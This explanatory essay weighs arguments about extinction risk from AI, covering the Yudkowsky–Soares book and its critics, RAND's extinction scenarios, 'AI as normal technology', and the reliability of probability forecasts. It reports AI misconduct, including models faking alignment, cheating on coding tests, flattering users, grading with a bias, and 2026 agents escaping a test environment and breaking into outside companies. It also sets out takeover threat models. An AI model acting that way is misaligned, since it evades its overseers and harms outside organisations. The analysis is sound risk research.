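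Yudkowsky responded that his argument does not depend on a fast takeoff. In a longer reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, MIRI researcher Max Harms pointed out that the book's takeover story deliberately uses an AI that cannot improve itself much until well after it has defeated humanity. Harms agrees that slow progress would help and that people should study weaker systems, but he denies that this amounts to a second try. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, engineers would know a lot from earlier space missions, but they might still get only one chance to deflect it.

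MIRI's supplement explains why tests on weaker systems might mislead. Suppose someone tests whether a colleague, Bob, would be a safe dictator by making him the mock dictator of a small town. Bob knows the townspeople are watching and can remove him, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to trick an AI into believing it can take over, but a system that falls for the trick is less capable than the one they are worried about. Using several superintelligences to police one another has the same problem, because that would also have to work the first time. A reply in the discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* similarly said that moving continuously between two conditions does not remove the need to generalise from one to the other.

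Yudkowsky, Soares and their defenders are probably right that nobody can fully test the decisive case in advance, but that does not mean the attempt would fail. MIRI grants that engineers with a solid theory sometimes succeed on the first try, as with space probes. The claim that extinction is nearly certain therefore rests on the judgement that AI research is nowhere near that standard and will not reach it in time. MacAskill asked how anyone can be so confident of this when researchers may have help from AI systems close to human level. Collier, replying to Harms under his post, said she would agree that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high. Yudkowsky and Soares had set themselves the harder task of showing that no current plan can work.

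### Whether current systems have human-like goals

Collier also doubts that training produces alien goals. Companies train AI systems on human writing, which is full of human values and ways of thinking, and the systems' misbehaviour so far has been easy to understand. For example, chatbots flatter users because flattery keeps people engaged. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives "Sydney" as an example of strangeness. Sydney was a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that flew into a jealous rage after failing to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier replies that jealousy is hardly alien, and that companies have since made such open hostility very rare. She adds that Yudkowsky already expected alien values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would design AI by hand, so current training methods can't have been his original reason.

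The authors answer that companies suppress bad behaviour without finding its cause. MIRI's *Will there be warning shots?* notes that flattery was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases that MIRI links to psychosis and suicide. The book also describes Anthropic's Claude models cheating on coding problems and pretending to be aligned. Harms adds that a weak system might show no interest in taking over only because such plans are not yet useful to it.

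Collier agrees that today's techniques may not work on far more capable systems. Good behaviour now may be poor evidence that later systems will be safe, but that doesn't show their goals will turn alien. The case that extinction is likely needs a separate reason to expect alien goals, and for this it relies on a general account of training.

Changing Lanes' *Book Review* raises a more basic objection, that the book never establishes that a capable system must want anything. When the reviewer reposted it, he conceded that newer evidence might support the book's argument. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts. When it told them that a negative judgement would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, they gave positive judgements about 74% of the time. When it told them that a positive judgement would lead to punishment, the figure fell to 3%. A preference seems to have affected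 the models' grading, although wanting to spare someone punishment is a rather human preference.

### Whether the analogies carry too much

The book relies heavily on a comparison with natural selection. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, accepts the comparison as an aid to intuition but objects that the book mostly ignores the differences between evolution and reinforcement learning, the training method that rewards a system for desired behaviour. One difference is that natural selection has no foresight, whereas developers can inspect the results, change the rewards and train again. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* criticises the book for supporting an extraordinary claim with a chain of thought experiments. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) also found the evidence lacking, although they regard the book as the nearest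 thing to a canonical case for AI doom.

One reply to the charge that this argument is unscientific is that sometimes nobody can test the conditions that matter. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions in a vast range of cases, but it would fail for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The only early hints were small anomalies, such as an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. On this view, many successful experiments on weak AI could give the same false confidence.

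That is another analogy, and a good reason for caution. It shows that a well-tested theory can break down under new conditions, but not how often this happens, so it isn't enough to support a claim of near-certainty. In his Lawfare review of the book, Jakub Kraus called its thesis unproven because three questions remain open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

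### The agent incidents of 2026

The OpenAI agents that hacked into another company in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment and were trying to cheat on the test. Anthropic then found that its own models had broken into three outside organisations. DT Next reported that Soares called the OpenAI case "GPT's first felony". The incidents support his view that training does not reliably make systems respect the limits their developers set, and that developers can overlook ways around those limits. They are much weaker evidence about the goals of a superintelligence. The OpenAI agents were apparently after a better test result, which is close to what training rewards, and nothing in these reports shows that they wanted lasting power or could have defeated a determined human response. Gradualists can point out that the failures came early enough for people to react. *Preparing for a warning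 shot* notes that early arguments about AI safety often assumed there would be no such warnings, an assumption that now looks weaker. MIRI never ruled warnings out, but its *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* argues that they don't help people who don't know what to do with them. The case for gradual correction will be stronger if developers can trace this behaviour to its causes and remove them, while Yudkowsky and Soares will have better grounds for pessimism if developers can only make it rarer.

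## The case that extinction this century is very unlikely

Some people who know the arguments well, including Thorstad and the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, put the risk of extinction from AI this century far below 1%. They argue that killing every human is physically hard, that powerful AI will arrive late or spread slowly, and that institutions will respond to smaller disasters before one that kills everyone can happen.

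### Whether AI could kill everyone

In 2025, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, tried to work out how AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, described the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove this. They counted only the death of the entire species as extinction, and asked whether AI could cause it if it tried, not whether it would try.

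The team first considered nuclear war and concluded that some people would most likely survive even if AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. Bombing the places with the most fuel to burn would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland.

Pathogens were harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, and that AI could spread them around the world quickly. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find and kill them after the people who run its power supply and data centres had died. In *On the Extinction Risk from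 Artificial Intelligence*, RAND's researchers could not determine whether this scenario presents a likely extinction risk, but "cannot rule out the possibility", according to extracts in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. Factories can make greenhouse gases that are much more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer's team calculated that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, would leave nowhere for humans to live, whereas people could survive warming from carbon dioxide by moving towards the poles. RAND called this scenario "a true extinction threat" and said it could falsify the team's hypothesis, although it was unclear how AI would help cause it.

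RAND concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction: that goal, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. In all three scenarios, the researchers thought extinction implausible unless someone or something intended it, and very difficult even then. But they examined each method mostly on its own. They acknowledged that an attacker might combine methods, for example by using nuclear weapons on the survivors of a pandemic, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

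The study is good evidence that killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. It is weaker evidence that the risk is far below 1%, because RAND gave no probability and found one method that could physically work. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI system with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposes halting AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe.

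Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks making and spreading a pathogen is harder than people in AI assume. In a September 2026 CNN report carried by Scripps News, he compared the work to building a Lego model without instructions, because the components have to come together in the right order, at the right temperature and in the right environment, and one misplaced piece can ruin the result. If this were easy, he said, drug design would be easy too. He also said that anyone can find blueprints for chemical weapons online, yet they are rare because laws and law enforcement control the supply chains.

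Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in the same report that scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run. A much more capable system might trick a scientist into making and releasing a virus. That would get around some of the supply controls, but the virus would still have to work. Xing's comparison with drug design suggests that cleverness is a poor substitute for laboratory trial and error, at least when people do the work. How far this holds for a system much more capable than people is unknown, and Xing regards appeals to such a system as "handwaving".

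Physical barriers also protect nuclear facilities, which have no connection to the public internet. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, noted that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to enter on a USB drive. Isolation did not keep Stuxnet out, though, and it offers less protection against an AI system that can persuade someone to carry in the drive.

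The best reply to RAND is that extinction may not require intent. Soares told CNN that AI systems that wanted to run more computers and did not care about people would by default make the world a place where humans could not survive. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament that Hadshar described considered similar possibilities, such as machines cooling the Earth to suit themselves. Other forecasters replied that AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill millions of people in remote places, and might look for resources in space instead. But living in a remote place would not protect people from a change to the whole planet, although it does help against an attacker who has to find them.

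### Gaining control without killing everyone

RAND's study also leaves out disempowerment, which does not require anyone to die. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, made this its main objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million or so inhabitants. On this view, an AI system could take control by similar means and then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

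This weakens two of RAND's obstacles. A system in control of a living population could have people build the robots it needed before it replaced them, and it would not have to hide its preparations. The example from 1940 is less convincing as evidence that AI could gain control, because Germany already had an army and an air force. Most of the Dutch population also survived the occupation, so it is an example of conquest without extinction. A person could accept the Observatory's argument and raise their estimate for disempowerment a lot but their estimate for extinction only a little.

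### Whether powerful AI will come late

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad separately argues against an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Such growth would have to keep accelerating for a long time, and he gives several reasons to doubt that it would. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Chip makers, for example, kept up a steady rate of improvement for decades, but by 2014 this took about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. One slow part of the research process can also hold up all the others, and growth eventually meets physical limits.

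However, diminishing returns do not necessarily stop a feedback loop. The eighteenfold increase in research effort amounts to just over four doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or about twenty times, so each doubling of effort came with almost five doublings of the transistor count. For AI research, the estimates cited by Chan and colleagues suggest that progress would accelerate if nothing else held it back. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is therefore stronger, since AI researchers may still have to wait for computing power and experiments.

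In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that current systems are close to sustaining their own improvement. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on, but Klainerman regards this as progress on one component under human direction. He compares it to research on the origin of life, where after seventy years chemists have produced many of the components of a cell but cannot make a living cell from ordinary chemicals. He also doubts that a system trained to meet a fixed objective could invent a new framework like calculus or quantum mechanics, and expects people to supply the major new ideas in AI for the foreseeable future.

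The comparison with cells may overstate the difficulty. Chemists have to get every part of a cell working together before it lives, whereas an AI company already has a working research process and can automate it one task at a time. Progress could speed up greatly while people still do the tasks that AI can't. Full automation might then arrive later than its proponents expect, but not necessarily after 2100.

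### Whether its effects will spread slowly

The most influential argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. Developers first invent a method, then companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations slowly change how they work. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Electric generators made little difference to measured productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their factories to get large gains.

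Safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases. Experience also takes longer to gather where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop.

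In a later explanation, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because many limits on what AI can do lie outside the system itself. An AI that improves its own design still can't repeal a regulation or reorganise a hospital. For this reason, they do not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, and they also consider it a long way off.

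The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes most of this, including the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that strict limits apply to its progress. Some evidence from 2026 favours the critics. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems beat champion debaters at persuasion and were almost three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This makes the prediction much harder to defend, though it does not quite settle it, since giving to charity may not be against a donor's interests.

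Other supposed limits of AI have weakened too, so they now give less reason to expect powerful AI to come late. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and in October it released hundreds more AI-generated manuscripts. Klainerman accepts that many of the claimed results are correct but denies that they show an ability to create new theories. Hubinger says self-improvement is happening faster than Anthropic expected, which conflicts with the view that it is far away, although he works for a company with an interest in the matter and Klainerman interprets the same progress differently.

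Narayanan and Kapoor have since made clear that slow adoption does little to protect people from misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology (*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). A criminal can use a new system on the day it comes out, even if a hospital may take ten years to install it. Their case for low risk from misuse therefore depends on whether defenders can keep up.

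### Whether smaller disasters would prompt a response

They are fairly optimistic that defenders can. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices fell suddenly and automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. On the internet, computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. Companies responded with better browsers and operating systems, faster repairs, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. Some of the testing tools, which attackers could also download for free, found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders still gained more from them because they had better access to their own systems.

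Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "resilience" for this capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, and they prefer it to strict control over who can have powerful AI. If safety depends on keeping a technology from people who would misuse it, one cheaper training method could remove the protection. They would also strengthen defenses at the stages after a pathogen is designed, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

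They admit that governments have done too little of this so far. Many schools, hospitals and power grids have weak defences, and the American government has not acted even on measures that people on both sides support. Their guide also notes that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. Slow institutions delay defences against AI as well as its spread.

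Recovery from earlier failures also depended on those failures being limited. Engineers could repair software after a worm had spread because they were still alive and in control. The argument for a very low risk requires institutions to learn enough from limited disasters to prevent one that causes extinction. This is plausible if AI failures get worse gradually, but much less plausible if the most dangerous systems behave well until they can overpower humanity, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

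### What survival so far shows

History seems to support the optimists. Humanity has survived ice ages, plagues and eighty-one years of nuclear weapons, and famous predictions of disaster have failed. In "The Population Bomb" (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Yudkowsky's early forecast about nanotechnology failed too.

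Survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species. Imagine a thousand planets, each with its own civilisation. If the risk of extinction is 1% a century, about 904 civilisations remain after a thousand years. If the risk is 50% a century, only about one remains. Historians on every surviving planet find the same unbroken record of survival, so the record can't tell them which risk they faced. In terms of probability:

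P(no past extinction | high risk, someone is looking) = P(no past extinction | low risk, someone is looking) = 1

Anyone who checks whether humanity has survived so far will find that it has, whether the risk of extinction was high or low, and evidence that is equally probable on two hypotheses does not favour either. Philosophers disagree about how far to take this reasoning, because observers may be more likely to exist at all if the risk was low. Even without this problem, a short record of survival would be weak evidence about the risk. If nuclear weapons had carried a constant 1% chance of extinction every year since 1945, humanity would still have had about a 44% chance of reaching 2026.

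Evidence from other species and from before humans existed is more useful for estimating natural risks than risks from AI. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, notes that past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened today. It also lists AI among the new threats that people have created, and we have no historical data on how often a species survives building machines more capable than itself.

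The failure of past predictions has a similar limitation. Every prediction of human extinction so far has been wrong, but nobody would be alive to observe a correct one. Ehrlich's prediction is a fairer test, because people would have survived the famine to confirm it. Its failure is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of disaster, but it counts much less against a 5% estimate of extinction risk, since someone who gives that estimate expects humanity to survive.

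### Low risk because AI is late, and low risk because it is manageable

Two people can reach almost the same low estimate of extinction risk from AI for very different reasons. Suppose one gives human-level AI a 2% chance of arriving this century and a 10% chance of causing extinction if it does, for an overall risk of 0.2%. The other gives it a 90% chance of arriving but thinks people can manage it, and so gives it only a 0.2% chance of causing extinction if it arrives, for an overall risk of 0.18%. If rapid progress then persuades both that arrival is 95% likely, the first person's estimate of the overall risk rises to 9.5%, while the second's rises only to 0.19%.

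Klainerman's doubts about self-improvement are mainly reasons to expect powerful AI to arrive late. The physical obstacles that RAND describes and the adaptability of institutions are reasons to think AI will be manageable, although a very rapid advance could leave institutions less time to adapt. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected powerful AI by 2100, so they also belong among those who think it manageable. Many forecasts combine the two reasons. For example, in a survey that Hadshar reported, superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070.

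Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability of extinction, but their guide contains two arguments, and they say a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other. The economic argument is that AI will take decades to change society. The safety argument is that people can control AI without solving alignment, and that such control doesn't seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. They also say a new AI breakthrough should not, by itself, make anyone more sceptical of their views, though they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

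Failures of control count more directly against the safety argument than new capabilities do. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. But the OpenAI agents that broke into another company in July 2026 were still in a test environment, inside one of the companies best placed to contain them. People stopped the attack and the damage was limited, as a defender of Narayanan and Kapoor's view would expect, but the agents had already proved harder to control than the guide suggests.

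## The case that these probabilities are too weak to guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), that nobody has good enough grounds to put a number on the risk. This objection does not depend on how fast AI spreads or how well people can control it. They object to governments acting on the numbers because a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons, and an unexplained estimate of 10% does not provide any. They don't object to researchers forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to companies using the results.

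### Three ways to justify a probability

Critics of these probabilities argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic with past frequencies, a reliable theory or a record of good forecasts, and that none of these exists for extinction from AI.

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have accidents. Choosing which drivers to count as similar, a group called a reference class, takes some judgement, but a different choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. For AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

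A theory can support a probability estimate even when there are no past cases to count. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI is the assumption that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less well supported than the physics of asteroids, and it concerns only when such AI will arrive, not whether people will lose control of it.

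That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. Others might trust it because of a good record, but success in one field may not carry over to another. Few people would believe a forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year, even one who had predicted many elections correctly.

Rare events also make a record hard to check. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below a floor, ε, of 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecasters answer different questions. Only a fraction ε of the questions fall below the floor, and on those the cautious forecaster loses only about ε points each under a common scoring rule, the logarithmic score. The better forecaster's average advantage is therefore about ε², while the luck in an average of N scores shrinks only as 1/√N.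 Leaving out constants, the advantage becomes visible when

1/√N < ε², or N > 1/ε⁴

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare risks, because detecting it in a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1% would take about 100 million forecasts.

However, the result depends heavily on the choice of questions. Suppose the cautious forecaster answers 300 unrelated questions about one-in-a-million events and says 1% each time. If 1% were right, about three of the events should happen, and the chance that none would is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore reveal that the forecaster overestimates very rare events. They still couldn't show that skill with other rare events carries over to AI.

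### Whether anyone could prove the forecasts wrong

Khlaaf, who made the point about isolated nuclear facilities, also said in the same CNN report, carried by Scripps News, that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim, because otherwise it resembles a religious argument. Xing wanted "measurable evidence" before anyone makes laws. Soares considers the details of how AI would kill people beside the point, because a self-improving system would find methods beyond human imagination. If he is right, pointing out an obstacle to any particular method does little to refute him, which worries his critics.

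Survival would also be weak evidence against a forecast like Hubinger's. If someone found 10% and 0.1% equally credible as estimates of the risk by 2036, surviving to that year would lower their confidence in the 10% estimate only from 50% to 47%. But the low estimate is just as hard to test, so falsifiability is no reason to prefer it. Some parts of the argument are easier to test, such as whether AI systems resist correction.

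### How much the answer depends on the question

Some of the best evidence for distrusting these probabilities comes from people who collect forecasts. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its 2022 tournament, includes a survey of 912 American college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

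In a follow-up survey, the institute asked respondents from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X". It first showed them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, from 5% (1 in 20) to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

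The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show how much each contributed. Format alone does matter. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see a risk of "1 in 20" as greater than one of 5%. Someone who wants to say "very unlikely" might therefore choose a smaller probability when answering in odds. But the examples may well have mattered more, because they made answers in the millions seem normal. Showing the same ten examples as percentages would help separate the two effects.

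The experiment suggests that most of these people had no settled number in mind, but it doesn't show that the true risk is 1 in 15 million. Other surveys of the public also vary. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found a median of about 15% among Americans for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%.

Experts who have thought about the risk for years would probably be harder to sway, but the institute tested the two formats only on the public. Its research director, Ezra Karger, acknowledged the general problem in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024): "We don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

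### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

The tournament also asked about nearer events, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The institute reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI, as shown by the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
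|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The rapid improvement of language models probably explains all four mistakes, so they are not independent. Forecasters also did not underestimate every technology. They overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024, with the superforecasters' median at 32 times the actual amount and the experts' at 60 times.

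Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. Individuals in both groups did better than the public but did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk, so the record doesn't help choose between the AI experts' 3% for extinction from AI and the superforecasters' 0.38%. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that, if either group's risk estimates deserved weight, it was the superforecasters'. The later results weaken that preference. But someone who underestimates what AI can do hasn't necessarily underestimated how dangerous it will be, and the resolved questions don't test forecasts of danger.

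Discussion did not resolve the disagreement either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025) reported that four months of debate, with incentives to share good arguments, left both sides' views roughly unchanged. In the institute's later adversarial collaboration, participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. Karger told Rodriguez that participants expected the best of these questions to close only about one percentage point of a 25-point gap.

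### What agreement among language models is worth

Many estimates that agree may be no more convincing than one. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives a good example of why. In November 2026, Kauk asked a large number of language models for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", a question taken from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. He analysed the answers of 241 models from 33 developers.

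The models' median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question, the median was 5% and the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, including published polls. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The models' training data may also have included the survey question and its published results.

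Independence matters because averaging cancels only the errors that estimates do not share. If n estimates are equally accurate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, together they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With ρ at 0.5, 241 models are worth about two. With ρ at 0.9, they are worth barely more than one. Nobody can measure ρ here without knowing the true risk, and close agreement is no substitute, because models that all copied the same wrong number would agree perfectly.

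Two of Kauk's results don't look like simple copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model gave 7.0% at the lowest prices and 13.2% at the highest. Longer reasoning barely changed the models' best guess but raised the upper limit of their stated range. Kauk considers the possibility that capable models are beginning to understand their own abilities, but says the results don't show it. As a better test, he suggests training models without published estimates and checking whether they still answer about 10%.

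People also repeat one another's estimates. Hinton called 10% reasonable after Hubinger had published it. Because nobody can wait until 2100 to score a forecast, the 2022 tournament rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that future forecasters will start from the tournament's published medians and adjust them only slightly. Estimates could then converge even if nobody has learned more about the risk.

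### Whether the estimates are too high or too low

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Giving a high p(doom) has also become a way to show commitment to AI safety. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so someone unsure of the risk has reason to report a figure towards the top of their range.

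The point about scoring is weaker than it looks. A forecaster who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected logarithmic score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. That is close to the top of the range on a log scale, but it is also the probability the forecaster should hold, so the scoring rule hasn't inflated the estimate.

*The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) makes a different objection, that expert judgement fails to reflect tail risk, the risk of rare and extreme events. Forecasters in tournaments estimate the probability that an event happens, but the expected harm from a war or pandemic also depends on its severity, and a small error in the probability can produce a huge error in the estimated size of the worst cases. This objection applies less to extinction, which either happens or doesn't. Still, if experts miss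 extreme risks, their estimates could be too low as easily as too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons to expect underestimates less persuasive than the reasons to expect overestimates, and they deliberately leave them out of their essay. They think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI. That is a political view, not evidence about whether the estimates are too high or too low.

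### Whether a decision can do without a number

The most common reply is that governments have to decide anyway. Karger argued that people making policy already rely on forecasts without stating them, and that writing the forecasts down lets others see where they disagree. In ordinary cost-benefit terms, a measure that costs C and removes a fraction f of a risk p of losing L is worth taking if

p > C / (f × L)

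If f × L is a thousand times C, a government that rejects the measure on cost-benefit grounds is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%.

Leaving out the number can also cause confusion. Friedman recalls in *The Value of Precision* that in 1961 President Kennedy asked his military chiefs about a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. They privately put its chance of success at about 30% but wrote that it had "a fair chance", which Kennedy took to mean the odds were good. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replying to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, adds that numbers let people track who has been right about AI progress.

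Numbers can also confuse people. Lina Khan, then chair of America's Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

The reply succeeds only in part, because a decision implies at most an upper or lower limit on the risk, and a government might reject a measure because it violates people's rights or wouldn't work. Policymakers also need to know how much a measure would change the risk, which a single p(doom) doesn't show. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect one. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their products more controllable as a normal part of developing them.

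But Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement themselves when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They have no past frequencies, tested theory or forecasting record to support that either. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Another reader asked why governments shouldn't also make sure their policies help if the risk is high.

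### Whether rough numbers can rank risks

Estimates that are useless as exact figures may still show which risks deserve more attention. The graduates' answers give this idea some unexpected support. Their median for AI was two fifths of their median for all causes of extinction when they answered in percentages and half when they answered in odds, even though the estimates given as odds were hundreds of thousands of times lower. In the tournament, AI's share was about two fifths for superforecasters and half for domain experts, although the experts' estimates were several times higher.

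Shared assumptions could produce the same pattern, and the probability of extinction from AI can't exceed the total probability of extinction. Ranking also fails when the plausible ranges overlap, as they would if one risk might be anywhere from 0.01% to 10% and another from 0.1% to 1%. Even a correct ranking can only help divide a fixed budget between risks. It gives little guidance on how large that budget should be, and it can't justify halting AI development.

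### Whether disagreement rules out a risk near zero

Some people conclude from the weakness of the numbers that the risk is negligible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why that doesn't follow. An argument that a disaster is very unlikely gives its probability only if the argument is sound, so the full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

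Suppose the risk is one in a million if an argument is correct, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 1%. The total risk is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Ord and his colleagues used safety calculations for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case.

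Disagreement among informed people is one sign that an argument may be flawed. Someone who puts the risk at 0.001%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the tournament's AI experts are right to put it at 3%, should raise their estimate to about 0.3%. The same reasoning barely affects pessimists, since someone at 95% who gives a 10% weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% should come down only to about 86%.

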